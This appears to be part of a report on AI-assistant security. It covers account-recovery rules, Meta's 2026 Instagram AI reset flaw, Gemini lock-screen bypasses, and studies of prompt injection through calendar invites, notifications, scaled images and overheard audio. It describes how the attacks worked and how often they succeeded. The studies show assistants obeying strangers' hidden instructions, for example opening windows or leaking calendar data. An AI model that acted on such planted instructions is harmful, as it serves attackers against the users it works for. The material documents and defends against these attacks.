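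Some in the industry are looking to passkeys and digital driving licences instead, as in a paper by the Better Identity Coalition and the American Bankers Association, discussed in Biometric Update's *Passkeys offer potential solution to increased deepfake attacks on financial services*. A passkey is a secret key held on the customer's device, which signs a fresh challenge at each login. A cloned voice can't produce that signature. But a thief doesn't need to forge a passkey if a helpline will register a new one for a persuasive caller, so passkeys move the problem to account recovery.

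### NIST's rules on telephone codes and recovery

NIST still permits login codes sent by text message or telephone call because some public services need them, but it classes them as *restricted*, the only method with that status. An agency that uses them must offer an unrestricted alternative, warn users about the risks, and plan for when the method is no longer acceptable. Before sending a code, the agency should consider warning signs that someone else has taken over the number, such as a recent SIM change or a move to another operator. Intruders were able to post as Jack Dorsey because they had taken over his phone number.

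The NIST rule most relevant to the helpline example covers *binding*, or adding a new login method to an account. NIST grades logins at three assurance levels, the second of which generally requires two factors. To add a login method, the user must log in at the highest level the account currently supports or the highest level at which the new method will work, whichever is lower. Changing a registered telephone number also counts as binding. A caller who has passed only one weak check therefore can't replace the second factor on a two-factor account.

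The honest customer who has lost a phone can't meet that requirement either. For this, NIST has separate rules on account recovery, with four main methods:

- a recovery code that the user saved earlier
- a code that the service sends to an address already on file
- a code sent to a trusted friend or relative
- a repeat of part of the original identity check.

A saved recovery code has at least 64 random bits, too many to guess, but a code sent on demand may have only six digits. Under NIST's limit of 100 wrong guesses, an attacker has a one in 10,000 chance of guessing a six-digit code. The more practical danger is that the service sends the code to the wrong person. NIST therefore requires the service to verify any unchecked recovery address with a confirmation code before sending recovery codes to it.

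NIST forbids services to send login codes by email but lets them send recovery codes that way. It also lets a service add its own recovery method, such as talking to an agent, if the service documents a risk analysis. But if nobody has verified the user's real-world identity, recovery must involve a saved code, a sent code or a recovery contact, so an agent couldn't restore the account based only on a convincing story.

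To compensate, NIST requires a service to send the account holder a notice after every recovery. The service must support at least two notification addresses per account and send the notice to all of them, except that postal addresses are required only in certain cases. The notice must explain what to do if the account holder didn't request the recovery.

### The Instagram resets of 2026

Meta had an AI support tool that could start password resets for people locked out of their Instagram accounts. It worked by text chat, not telephone, but it had the same kind of fault as the helpline example. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that users could ask the tool to email them a reset link. The system failed to check that the email address they gave matched the one on the account, so a stranger could name an account, give a different address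 and receive the link.

According to Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach began on 17 April, was discovered on 31 May, and affected 20,225 people. The number of hijacked accounts may be lower. Meta described its Nebraska count of 37 as an upper bound because the real owners may have requested some of the resets, and the total is probably an upper bound for the same reason.

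According to Meta, an attacker who had reset the password could get into the account only if the owner hadn't turned on two-factor authentication. But The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reports that the attackers bypassed two-factor authentication. Meta has an interest in the milder version, but it gave it in a formal notice to a state official, and Whittaker (2026) describes the same limit in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. If Meta is right, the second factor protected people because the tool could replace only the password.

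Accounts also differ on what part the AI played. The Decoder calls the attack a prompt injection, and Whittaker writes that hackers tricked the chatbot. Meta maintains that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in a separate code path. By Meta's account, the attackers did not have to persuade the model to break a rule. A stricter chatbot might have refused some requests, but the reliable fix is to compare the two addresses in ordinary code, which Meta says it will do before relaunching the tool.

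Still, "worked properly" is a generous description, because Meta had connected a tool that anyone could use to a function that could reset passwords, and the function didn't verify the requester's identity. Together, the tool and the function were a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, whichever of them contained the bug. Meta disabled the tool, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made affected users pass a security check.

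### Testing AI voice agents

Companies also use AI models to answer telephone calls, and the model itself may question the caller. *Aegis* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026) tested this arrangement in three simulated services: a bank call centre, a logistics dispatcher, and an IT support desk whose duties included password resets and account recovery.

An attacking program built on GPT-4o held conversations of up to ten turns with each agent. It played five characters, including an impatient customer, a confused elderly person and someone pretending to work for the company. Its attacks fell into five categories: getting past authentication, extracting private data, gaining extra privileges, planting false instructions in records, and wasting the service's resources. Privilege escalation had its ordinary meaning here, so a bank caller might, for example, try to get round a daily transfer limit. A second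 model read the transcripts and judged whether the agent had complied.

Li and colleagues ran the tests with two kinds of database access. With direct access, the agent could read customers' raw records. With query-only access, it had to send requests through an intermediate layer and saw only the results. The table gives the attackers' success rates for the two categories closest to a credential reset.

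| Model behind the agent | Authentication bypass: direct access | Authentication bypass: query-only | Privilege escalation: direct access | Privilege escalation: query-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 0% | 9.5% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.6% | 0% | 10.6% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.2% | 0% | 14.4% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6% | 0% | 8.4% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.2% | 0% | 6.4% | 3.2% |
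| Qwen2 Audio | 18.0% | 0% | 27.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-omni | 16.4% | 0% | 24.4% | 12.4% |

Query-only access also cut privacy leaks to zero. The bank agent's instructions suggest why a design like this helps. The agent passes the caller's phone number and security answer to a function, which returns a session token if they are correct. The functions that show balances or move money require that token, so a caller can't reach them just by persuading the model. Privilege escalation fell by much less, because a caller with a valid session can still ask for something the rules forbid, and the agent has to notice.

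With the restriction, attempts to plant false instructions succeeded more often against all five GPT and Gemini models, rising from 3.6% to 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and less often only against the two Qwen models.

The zero success rates are uncertain. Li and colleagues describe 250 conversations per model, with 50 in each category, and no successes in 50 independent tries is still compatible with a true rate of almost 6%. The sample size is also unclear, because a rate such as 10.4% can't come from 50 tries. Human attackers got past authentication more often than the synthetic callers did, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

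Query-only access didn't improve the security question either. The bank asked for something like a pet's name or a city of birth, and a thief who has looked this up will receive a valid token. The study tested whether an agent follows its procedure, and didn't measure voiceprints or cloned voices. Its bank agent was also told never to send customers to another channel for basic account inquiries, which keeps calls short but rules out one of the simplest responses to a suspicious caller.

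### Keeping a way back in

Closing the telephone line would stop telephone resets, but it would also cut off people who have lost their only phone or can't use an app. Recovery is partly a security service, because people whose accounts have been stolen need it as much as people who have forgotten a password. Theft victims usually have less proof of ownership, because the thief has changed the account details. *41 State Attorneys General tell Meta to do better* (Dissent, 2024) reproduces part of a letter in which the officials complained of a dramatic rise in both takeovers and lockouts on Facebook and Instagram.

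The Decoder reports that in the Instagram thefts, valuable usernames changed hands within minutes, while owners who disputed a theft went through a manual review that took days. A waiting period before a reset takes effect would shift some of the delay to the thief. NIST accepts that account recovery may involve long waits, since people rarely need it.

A delay helps only if the owner hears about the reset and can stop it. Suppose that 5% of owners never see the notice and half of the rest see it within six hours, with half of those remaining seeing it in each further six hours. (These figures are invented.) The share of owners still unaware after T hours is

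0.05 + 0.95 × 2^(−T/6).

That comes to 52.5% after six hours, 10.9% after a day and 5.0% after three days. After about a day, the bank would gain more by reaching the missing 5% than by making everyone wait longer, which is a good reason to have a second notification address. The bank must also send the notices to contacts that were on file before the call, because a thief who can change the address first will receive the warning instead of the owner.

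Waiting is hard on someone who needs to pay rent today. A bank could instead restore access at once but with limited rights. For the first few days, the customer could see the balance and pay people they had paid before, but not add a new payee, raise a limit or change the contact details. Most customers would barely notice, while a thief would have few ways to take money out. The restriction on contact details matters most, because a thief who changed them could stop later notices from reaching the owner.

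Removing access by telephone is also safer than granting it. NIST asks for only one authentication factor from someone reporting a lost or stolen login device, reasoning that leaving a compromised device active usually does more harm than cancelling one by mistake. A helpline could likewise freeze an account after a fairly weak check and require a much stronger one to unfreeze it. A malicious caller could still harm a customer by locking them out for a while, but couldn't use the call to get into the account.

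## AI assistants on locked phones

Services send many login and recovery codes to the customer's phone, and a thief who has the phone still has to get past its screen lock. According to Google's *Set screen lock on your Pixel phone*, the user has to unlock the phone each time they turn it on or wake the screen. They usually enter a PIN, pattern or password, and on some devices can use a fingerprint or face instead. Most apps then open without another check, so the screen lock is the main protection for the owner's messages, photos and email, and for any other account they have stayed logged in to.

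A locked phone still allows a few functions, such as emergency calls and the camera. Engineers can examine these one by one because each does a single job. An AI assistant is harder to contain because one text box leads to many apps, accepting both "set a timer for ten minutes" and "text my brother that I need money". The assistant also stays logged in as the owner while the phone is locked, although the requester has shown only that they are holding the phone or are within range of its microphone. This makes the assistant a potential confused deputy, so it needs its own list of what it may do for someone who hasn't unlocked the phone.

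### What Gemini does on a locked phone

Google publishes such a list for Gemini, its AI assistant, in Google's *How your Gemini mobile app can help when your phone is locked*. It covers requests by touch and by voice:

| On a locked Android phone | Requests |
|---|---|
| Gemini responds | General questions; directions; searches for videos, hotels and flights; alarms and timers; music; flashlight and volume; most smart-home devices; new reminders, events, notes and lists; reading and answering messages in notifications |
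| Gemini responds if the owner has allowed it | Calls and text messages |
| Gemini asks for an unlock first | Requests that include personal content, such as reading the calendar |

The owner can also turn Gemini off on the lock screen altogether. On Google's Pixel Tablet, Gemini doesn't work until someone unlocks the device.

Under these rules, a stranger can add events to the owner's calendar but can't read existing ones. The rules protect privacy because adding an event reveals nothing. They do less to prevent false entries, although a fake appointment is usually a smaller problem than a leaked calendar.

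Messages in notifications fit the pattern less well, since they are personal and Gemini can read them aloud. Google may have allowed this because many phones already show notifications on the lock screen. But some messages contain login codes, which a thief holding the phone could use on another device. Strangers can also send messages that Gemini reads, so a notification may contain instructions meant for the model.

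The smart-home entry is also broad, because "most" devices could include more sensitive ones than Google's examples of smart displays and thermostats. If a locked phone can pass a request to a door lock, the main protection is the PIN that Google requires for certified locks, since the requester hasn't unlocked the phone.

Google has gradually expanded what its assistants can do on a locked phone. PhoneArena's *Gemini extensions are now accessible from your phone's lock screen* describes an update that let people use Gemini's extensions, its connections to other apps and services, without unlocking. The extensions worked by default for anyone who already used Gemini or the older Google Assistant on the lock screen, so consent given for fewer functions now covered the extensions too. Google was more careful with calls and messages. Android Authority reported that the setting to allow them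 from the lock screen was off by default when it reached beta users.

Another setting controls whether Gemini can use the phone's messaging app at all. Google's *Send messages with the Gemini mobile app on Android* explains that the connection works automatically, subject to the phone's app permissions and other settings. A stranger should therefore be able to text from a locked phone only if the owner has left Gemini on for the lock screen, allowed calls and messages there, and kept the messaging app connected. If all three are on, the stranger can text as the owner without exploiting any fault. The faults that researchers reported in 2025 and 2026 matter because they let people bypass these settings when the owner had chosen the stricter option.

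### The faults reported in 2025

On 20 March 2025, a security researcher told Google about a way around the Android lock screen. *Android Lock Screen Bypass Through Google Gemini*, the researcher's account on the website of the security-testing company Payatu, lists Android 13, 14 and 15 as affected and reports that the researcher reproduced the fault on a Samsung Galaxy S23 FE and a Google Pixel 7 Pro.

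On the Samsung phone, the fault required a *race condition*, in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Gemini's screen could appear before the phone had checked the lock. The fault on the Pixel didn't require a race, because Gemini was already available from the lock screen. On both phones, the researcher could then use buttons on Gemini's screen that should have been inactive while the phone was locked.

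Through those buttons, the researcher could switch between the Google accounts on the phone without a PIN, read the full history of the owner's Gemini chats, write drafts in Gmail, and start a live session that used the camera and microphone. The researcher could also turn on the setting that allows calls and messages from a locked phone, and then send messages as the owner. Gemini could also fill the owner's online storage by exporting one generated report after another.

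The effects Payatu lists support the claim that an attacker at this point could use much of what Gemini could reach. They don't include opening a banking app, for example, so Payatu's description of the phone as "essentially 'open'" is too broad. According to Payatu, Google accepted the report and paid a reward. When the researcher published the details on 10 September 2025, almost six months after reporting them, Payatu still described the fixes as "being prioritised".

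In June 2025, while that report was still private, another researcher described a related fault. When someone launched an app from the lock screen, the app's contents could appear briefly before the lock covered them. A stranger could glimpse chat messages this way even if the owner had chosen to hide notification text. Gemini was one of several ways to launch an app from a locked phone. It normally showed a PIN prompt first, but not when the person controlled it with an external USB keyboard.

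That researcher also tried to find out whether Google's planned fix covered every way of launching an app or only links. Google appeared unwilling to say which, because the answer would have revealed information from someone else's report. Such confidentiality protects other researchers and users, but it makes it harder for the person who found one route to check whether the fix has closed the others.

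### The faults reported in 2026

In May 2026 the same researcher, Sandiyo Christan, reported in *Android Lock Screen Bypass via Google Gemini Deep Research Remains Unpatched* that a fully updated Pixel 6a running Android 16 was still exposed after the September disclosure. The new route used Deep Research, a Gemini feature that searches many sources and writes a long report. Christan claimed that someone holding the phone could get past the lock in under 60 seconds, and described the method as a way around a fix Google had already made.

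Privacy Guides' *Gemini is Allowing Attackers to Bypass the Android Lock Screen* quotes Christan's list of effects, which closely resembles the 2025 list. An attacker could switch accounts, copy the Gemini chat history, change security settings, and arrange to keep making calls and sending messages from the lock screen. Privacy Guides adds that the researcher thinks the original patch covered only part of the fault.

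Accounts differ on when Christan first told Google. A summary of Christan's 2026 article gives the year as 2024, and Privacy Guides writes that Google claimed to have patched the fault that year. March 2025 is better supported because it comes from Christan's own timeline, which lists each stage of Google's response and which Payatu published within six months of the report. A 2024 patch is also hard to reconcile with a September 2025 account in which the fixes were still pending.

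The most widely covered report came in July 2026. *Google's Gemini lets strangers send messages from your locked Android phone* (Cluley, 2026) summarises an article in The Register, a technology news site that had been receiving complaints since May. Someone holding a locked Android 16 phone could send SMS and WhatsApp messages without the PIN if the owner had left Gemini available on the lock screen.

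In the demonstration, the owner had withdrawn Gemini's access to the messaging app. Gemini therefore offered to hand the request to that app, and the phone was supposed to require the PIN before continuing. A particular multi-touch gesture bypassed the PIN check. The attacker could then reconnect other apps the owner had disconnected, including WhatsApp, again without a PIN. PhoneArena notes that the bug worked only under certain conditions but was trivial to reproduce.

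The owner in this case had made the more cautious choice by withdrawing Gemini's access. This should have stopped a stranger from sending messages through Gemini, but it led instead to a PIN prompt that the stranger could avoid.

Google confirmed the fault. ETV Bharat's *Android Bug Allowed Gemini To Let Anyone Send Messages From Your Locked* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who told The Register that Google had implemented a fix and that it was "scheduled for a full deployment this week". The spokesperson also said that the bug wasn't specific to Pixel phones, but didn't name the affected models. SC Media's *Android lock screen vulnerability allows Gemini to send messages without PIN* repeats the plan, and on 23 July Privacy Guides still described the fix as incoming. These articles all rely on The Register, so together they are only one source for Google's plan. They don't establish that the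 fix reached phones, or that anyone tested it afterwards against related gestures.

MITRE's *Lockscreen Bypass* (2017), an entry in its catalogue of attackers' techniques, says that makers of phones and operating systems generally patch lock-screen flaws once someone discloses them. If Christan is right, Google's earlier repair closed one way of reaching the protected functions but left another open.

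### Checking the prompt instead of the action

In a safe design, the PIN prompt is a screen that asks for the PIN and passes it to a component that checks it. If the PIN is wrong or missing, the phone stays locked. Immediately before sending a message, the function that sends it separately checks that either the phone is unlocked or the owner has allowed this action on a locked phone. Someone who made the prompt disappear therefore still couldn't send the message.

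The July fault suggests that Gemini worked differently. When the gesture skipped the prompt, the message was still sent, so it appears that no later step repeated the check. This inference rests on how the phones behaved, since Google hasn't explained the fault in these reports. It also fits the 2025 case, in which buttons became active on a screen that should have been out of reach, and both cases are failures of complete mediation. ETV Bharat reports that researchers place the July flaw in how Deep Research and the hand-over from Gemini to other apps manage authentication.

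Moving the check to the action takes more work than adding a prompt. The messaging app can't refuse every request while the phone is locked, because some owners have chosen to allow messages then. It has to check whether the phone is locked, which setting the owner chose, and whether the request came through Gemini. If Gemini passes along only "send this text to this number", the app lacks the information to decide, like the lock maker that receives an unlock instruction with no record of who spoke.

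### A separate path for each input device

In the USB keyboard case, the prompt failed in another way. On the same locked phone, Gemini required a PIN for a request made by touch but not for the same request made with the keyboard. Most likely, the developers attached the prompt to touch input, the usual way to use Gemini, and key presses from an external device took a different path through the software.

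Attaching checks to input devices also means writing many more of them. Suppose that a phone has m protected actions and n ways to make a request, and that each check has an independent probability e of being missing or faulty. If every combination needs its own check, the probability of at least one gap is

1 − (1 − e)^(mn).

If each action makes a single check, whatever the input device, the probability is

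1 − (1 − e)^m.

In an example with invented figures, an assistant supports 12 actions through four input methods, and each check has a 1% chance of error. If every combination of action and input method has its own check, there are 48 checks and a 38% chance of at least one gap. Adding a fifth input method raises the number of checks to 60 and the chance to 45%. With one check per action, shared by all input methods, the chance is 11%, and adding an input method doesn't change it.

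Developers reuse code, so real errors aren't independent. A mistake in an action's only check would also expose that action on every input device. But 12 checks are easier to test than 48, and a tester doesn't have to think of plugging in a keyboard.

Android has had a similar fault outside Gemini. OSV's *CVE-2025-22434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a possible lock-screen bypass caused by a logic error in the code that handles key gestures. An attacker could use it to gain privileges without any action by the owner. The entry doesn't mention an assistant, so this kind of mistake can happen without AI. An assistant makes the consequences worse because it connects the less protected input channel to many more functions.

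Seven years earlier, in June 2018, Microsoft fixed the same kind of flaw in Cortana, the voice assistant built into Windows 10. The flaw, CVE-2018-8140, let someone at a locked computer use Cortana to run commands with elevated permissions. Microsoft explained that Cortana took data from the computer's input services without considering its status, meaning in this case whether it was locked. The attacker needed physical access to the computer, and Cortana had to be enabled, much as the Gemini flaws required physical access to the phone and Gemini to be enabled on the lock screen.

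### Changing the rules from a locked phone

Some of these faults also let a stranger change what a locked phone is allowed to do. A short list of permitted actions provides little protection if one of them opens the settings page, because the stranger can then add "send messages" to the list, as in Saltzer and Schroeder's O'Hara example.

Both of Christan's reports and the July case include this fault. Cluley notes that when the owner later unlocks the phone and looks at the Gemini settings, WhatsApp is still connected. An owner who checks can therefore discover the change, but few people have a reason to look at settings they haven't touched.

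A colleague who is alone with the phone for a minute could turn on calls and messages for the lock screen and put the phone back. The next time the owner leaves the phone on a desk, the colleague could send a message by asking Gemini in the ordinary way. Because this no longer depends on the original fault, a patch that repaired the PIN prompt wouldn't stop it unless Google also reset the settings or asked owners to confirm them.

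The simplest rule is to require an unlock for any change that lets a locked phone do more, but not for changes that restrict it, since someone who turned features off would cause only a nuisance. The rule has to cover indirect changes too. In the July case, the attacker could connect WhatsApp without opening the settings page, because Gemini offered the connection in the chat.

Android already has a stronger check that could be used here, called Identity Check. According to Google, it requires a fingerprint or face for certain actions when the phone is away from places the owner has marked as trusted. During 2025, Google extended it to every feature and app that uses Android's standard biometric prompt. If Gemini's lock-screen settings used this prompt, a thief who reached them in the street would still need the owner's finger or face. It wouldn't help against a flatmate if home is a trusted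 place. Like the PIN prompt, it would also fail if the settings accepted a change without waiting for the result.

Cluley gives the common advice to turn off Gemini on the lock screen or, for people who want to keep it there, to turn off only calls and messages. The second option would have done little against the fault reported in 2025, because the attacker could turn the setting back on. Removing Gemini from the lock screen blocks the route these attacks shared on phones like the Pixel, but the owner then has to unlock the phone to ask for directions or set an alarm, which is awkward while driving or cooking.

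### Who could use these faults

Unlike the Instagram resets, which let strangers take over accounts from anywhere, the Gemini attacks required physical access to the phone, so a remote hacker couldn't use them on thousands of phones. Malware can attack a screen lock from a distance, but someone has to get it onto the phone first. MITRE lists several such programs, including BRATA, which can unlock an infected device remotely, and Escobar, which can request permission to disable the lock-screen password.

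A partner, flatmate or colleague can easily get physical access to a phone, while a stranger in another country would find it hard. People close to the victim may also know which contact would believe a false message. ETV Bharat warns that a thief could use a stolen phone to send fake kidnapping messages to the victim's family, which would be more convincing than messages from an unknown number. It doesn't cite a case.

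In the same update that covers Identity Check, Google announced longer lockouts after wrong guesses at the PIN, pattern or password. Longer lockouts help against a thief who has to guess, and the PIN still protects apps that Gemini can't reach. But the lockouts don't help if the thief can send messages through Gemini without a PIN.

The number of exposed phones is uncertain. The attack in the 2025 report required a race on the Samsung phone but not on the Pixel, and ETV Bharat mentions a Reddit user who couldn't reproduce the July fault on a Samsung phone. One failed attempt is weak evidence, since the user may have had different settings or mistimed the gesture. The successful demonstrations also involved only a few models. They establish that the faults existed, and Google's response supports the July report, but they don't show how often the attacks would work across Android phones or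 how many people were victims.

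## Messages, images and background sound treated as commands

The attacks on locked phones required someone to pick up the phone. With indirect prompt injection, a stranger can misuse an AI assistant remotely while the owner holds the unlocked phone and asks an ordinary question, such as what is on the calendar this week.

Strangers can add content to calendars, inboxes and web pages, and can play sound in a room, but this isn't supposed to let them give commands. A stranger may propose a meeting by sending an invitation, but only the owner may decide whether to open a window at home. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists emails, documents and calendar invites as places where indirect prompt injections can be hidden. Researchers have since shown the same fault with phone notifications, pictures and background sound.

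### Where the record of origin is lost

When the owner asks about the week's events, the assistant's software fetches them from the calendar, so it can identify the source of the text at that point. It then adds the text to the model's input, which also contains the owner's request. The model answers or calls a tool, which acts through the owner's account. Like a lock maker's server, the tool receives no record of who made the request. Developers can label the fetched text as calendar content, but the label only works if the model takes it into account, and the model can't reliably separate commands from data by content alone.

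*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes how Google had tried to contain this problem in Gemini. A central model, called the orchestrator, talks to the user and gives tasks to specialised agents, such as those for the calendar, email and home devices. Only the orchestrator can start an agent. Each agent keeps its working material private and returns only its output, so text in the calendar agent can't start the home agent directly.

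However, the calendar agent outputs a list of events that includes the stranger's title, so the title reaches the orchestrator, which can start every other agent. In the attacks on home devices, the text included an instruction for the orchestrator to wait for the user's next remark, such as a word of thanks, before using the home agent. By then the latest message came from the user, and the stranger's sentence was part of the earlier conversation. A polite reply therefore triggered an action the user had never requested, without anyone forging the user's identity.

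### Calendar invitations that reached home devices

Nassi and colleagues assumed an attacker with no special expertise in AI who knew the victim's email address and could send an invitation, an email or a shared document. They used their own accounts to demonstrate 14 attacks on Gemini's web and mobile apps and on Google Assistant. After reading invitations, Gemini opened the windows in an apartment, turned on the boiler and the lights, deleted a calendar event and streamed video of the user through Zoom. It also sent the titles of the user's meetings to a website the researchers controlled.

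The owner's settings determine whether an invitation reaches the calendar automatically. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only once the owner has responded by email. The stricter settings help against strangers, but not against a spouse, a boss or a former friend who has corresponded with the owner. Google warns that the "known senders" setting may reveal to senders that they aren't in the owner's contacts, which gives some owners a reason to avoid it.

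Google had already barred Gemini from some actions on gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors, according to a help page quoted by Willison (2024) in *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android*. The same page listed lights, climate control and window coverings among the things Gemini could operate. Such a limit works whichever channel the instruction comes from, because it depends only on the action. But it has to cover every dangerous action, and an open ground-floor window may be as useful to a burglar as an unlocked door. Google's certification rules call for a PIN before an assistant opens a window, but the account of the experiment doesn't mention one.

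The study shows that the attacks worked on a product in public use, but it gives no success rates. Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats as high to critical risk, using a scoring scheme they adapted from car security. That figure depends on their judgments of how harmful and how easy each attack would be.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair told Google about the attacks on 22 February 2025 and reproduce its full response on the study's website. Google began asking for explicit approval before risky operations involving Workspace data, several apps at once or control of devices. It also improved its detection of suspicious links and added a *content classifier*, a model meant to recognise and filter out malicious instructions. Google reran the original attacks with many variations and reported that the defences held. It called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded the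 attacks on video.

### Notifications and a misplaced "yes"

Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach, who co-wrote the calendar study, then looked for a way past the new defences. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes what he found. On Android, Gemini can read out notifications, including those from WhatsApp, Slack, Signal and text messages. Anyone who can message the user through such an app can therefore add text to the model's input.

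Yair's first result required no tools. A message could make Gemini announce an invented message from someone the user trusted, such as their manager. The attacker didn't need to know the person's name, because Gemini could take one from the other notifications. Checks on tools, such as a PIN on the door lock, don't prevent this because Gemini only speaks. The user may then act on the false message, and a driver can't easily check the screen.

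Tools were harder to reach. Gemini refused every time Yair tried the older method of planting an instruction that would take effect when the user next said something like "thanks". But it opened a window after it asked the user whether to do so and the user said yes. Yair inferred from this that a check compared the user's latest reply with Gemini's latest output to see whether the reply made sense as permission. SafeBreach's account includes no confirmation of this from Google.

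If the inference is right, the check didn't establish that the user had understood the question. In one version of the attack, Gemini asked about the window in a language the user didn't speak. In another, the question appeared on the screen but Gemini didn't read it aloud. Each time, Gemini also asked a harmless question that the user understood, and the user said yes to it. The software treated that "yes" as the answer to the question about the window and opened the window.

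Google had said that it would require explicit approval for controlling devices. Here the right person gave an approval, in their own voice and on the channel the system expected, but they were answering a different question.

Yair used the same method to start a Zoom video stream, though for this test he had set up the phone to send requests for SafeBreach's web address to his own server. Gemini checked the address it was asked to open, but then followed a redirect to the Zoom app without checking it or asking the user, which was another failure of complete mediation.

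The effects could also last longer than in 2025. The earlier attacks had failed to save anything to Gemini's long-term memory or schedule repeated actions. With a misplaced "yes", Yair got Gemini to remember a false name for the user and to set up a task that would read the user's recent messages every evening. Because this memory is tied to the Google account, a message to someone's phone could affect Gemini on their computer too. As with the changed lock-screen settings, fixing the original fault wouldn't by itself remove what an attacker had already stored.

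Yair reported the attacks on 17 August 2025, and on 14 November Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped them. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone had used the technique against real victims.

A better classifier makes attacks harder, but it screens messages by how they look rather than by what the sender is allowed to command. According to TechBriefly (2026), the security company Miggo got past a separate Google detection model with calendar instructions that seemed harmless. Gemini then wrote a summary of private meetings into a new event, which in workplaces was often visible to other participants. Google says in a post about its defences that indirect prompt injection isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

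In the calendar study, Nassi and colleagues had been more optimistic about layered defences. They estimated that combining five would make the attacks "unlikely", because they assumed an attacker would then need AI expertise, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the safeguards and months of preparation. Google's defences weren't the same five, so Yair's result doesn't directly test the estimate. Still, he found a way around them by trial and error, using ordinary messages, and reported it about two months after Google announced them.

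### A picture that changes when it shrinks

AI products often shrink large pictures before passing them to a model, so the model may receive a picture that looks different from the one the user sees. The software calculates each new pixel from a group of old ones, giving some more weight than others. An attacker who knows the calculation can alter the heavily weighted pixels so that text appears only in the smaller version.

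In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits demonstrates an attack on Gemini CLI, a version of Gemini that people use by typing commands. The user uploaded a picture that looked harmless, but the shrunken copy that Gemini received contained instructions. Gemini followed them and emailed information from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker through Zapier, a service that connects different apps.

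The action went through because the default configuration for Zapier's connection switched on an option called "trust", which made Gemini CLI approve every call to Zapier's tools without asking the user. With the option off, the user could have noticed that uploading a picture had led to a request to send an email.

Trail of Bits also got hidden instructions into several other products, including Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on a phone, and Vertex AI Studio, Google's tool for developers. Vertex AI Studio displayed the original picture instead of the shrunken copy, so even a careful user couldn't have seen the text. This attack takes more work than sending an invitation, because the attacker first has to find out how each product shrinks pictures. Trail of Bits doesn't report how often the attack succeeds.

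Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking pictures. If a product must change a picture, it should show the user the version the model will receive. The company considers it more important that text in a picture never start a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation.

A record of the channel would be misleading here. The user uploaded the picture, so the label "from the user" would be correct, even though a stranger wrote the hidden text. People often give assistants material made by others, such as a screenshot, a menu or a letter from the council. Uploading a document shows that the user wants help with it, but not that they want the assistant to follow any instructions it contains.

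### Speech played over the user's voice

A single audio recording can contain both the user's request and a stranger's instruction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, studied agents that keep listening during a spoken conversation and can operate other apps. While the user is talking to the agent, an attacker nearby plays another instruction. The attacker can't see inside the model, control what the user says or time the sound perfectly. Unlike the laser and ultrasonic commands researchers used against older assistants, this instruction has to compete with the user's voice, but the attacker doesn't have to wake the device because the user already has.

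The researchers describe the sound reaching the microphone as a sum,

y(t) = x_b(t) + x_adv(t),

where x_b(t) is the user's harmless speech at time t and x_adv(t) is the attacker's sound. The agent receives only y(t). With a calendar entry, the software knows the source and later loses track of it. A single microphone doesn't record the two sources separately in the first place.

Liu and colleagues built a set of tests from 200 pairs of instructions, each with one harmless request and one malicious one. The pairs covered eight scenarios: smart homes, finance, media files, software development, privacy, navigation, office work and system settings. In one pair, the user asked for the air conditioning to be turned up while the attacker asked for the burglar alarm to be switched off. The team generated 2,160 audio samples with synthetic voices, using ten types of attack in three groups:

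| Group | Types of attack | Audio samples | What a person nearby would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaudible | 2 | 432 | Little or nothing |
| Distorted | 5 | 1,080 | Noise or unclear speech |
| Confusing | 3 | 648 | A voice speaking very fast, in dialect or in a foreign language |

The researchers tested 11 models that accept sound, each connected to simulated tools, of which there were more than 50. They recorded which tools each model tried to use, and another model, Qwen-Max, helped judge whether the tested model had followed the attacker's instructions. They caution that the tool calls don't prove that every deployed product would carry out the same action. A real banking app, for example, might ask for a PIN before making a transfer. Qwen-Max could also introduce errors when judging the results.

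On average, the models followed the attacker in 49.37% of trials. The highest rate was 69.10%, for Gemini 3 Pro. The attacks also interfered badly with what the user wanted:

| Model | Followed the attacker | Completed the user's request, no attack | Completed the user's request, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.10% | 93.00% | 41.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.70% | 82.00% | 36.80% |
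| GPT-4o Audio | 49.60% | 83.00% | 29.30% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 45.10% | 93.50% | 34.60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 26.95% | 42.00% | 10.10% |
| Average of all 11 | 49.37% | 75.95% | 25.22% |

Liu and colleagues call the pattern a "capability paradox", because models that understand speech better also tend to pick up more of the attacker's speech. Across the 11 models, the correlation between success at ordinary requests and obedience to the attacker is about 0.8. Flash-Lite resisted the most attacks, but it completed fewer than half of the ordinary requests even without an attack, so some of its resistance was probably poor comprehension. Qwen3-Omni-Flash was the best at ordinary requests and still followed the attacker less often than average, so a model can evidently understand speech well without obeying every voice it hears.

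In some trials, a model carried out both the attacker's instruction and the user's request. One of the inaudible attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro in 86.5% of trials, and the model completed the user's request in 51%. These figures total 137.5%, so the model must have done both in at least 37.5% of trials. This is worse for users than having their request fail, because a user who gets the answer they wanted has little reason to suspect an attack.

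The type of attack mattered more than the choice of model. Average success ranged from 81.55% for one of the inaudible attacks to 5.77% for whispered commands. Success also varied with the wording of the opening phrase, from about 20% to 61% across six styles. The inaudible attacks depend on how a real microphone responds to sound that people can't hear, so a digital simulation poorly predicts how well they work in a room.

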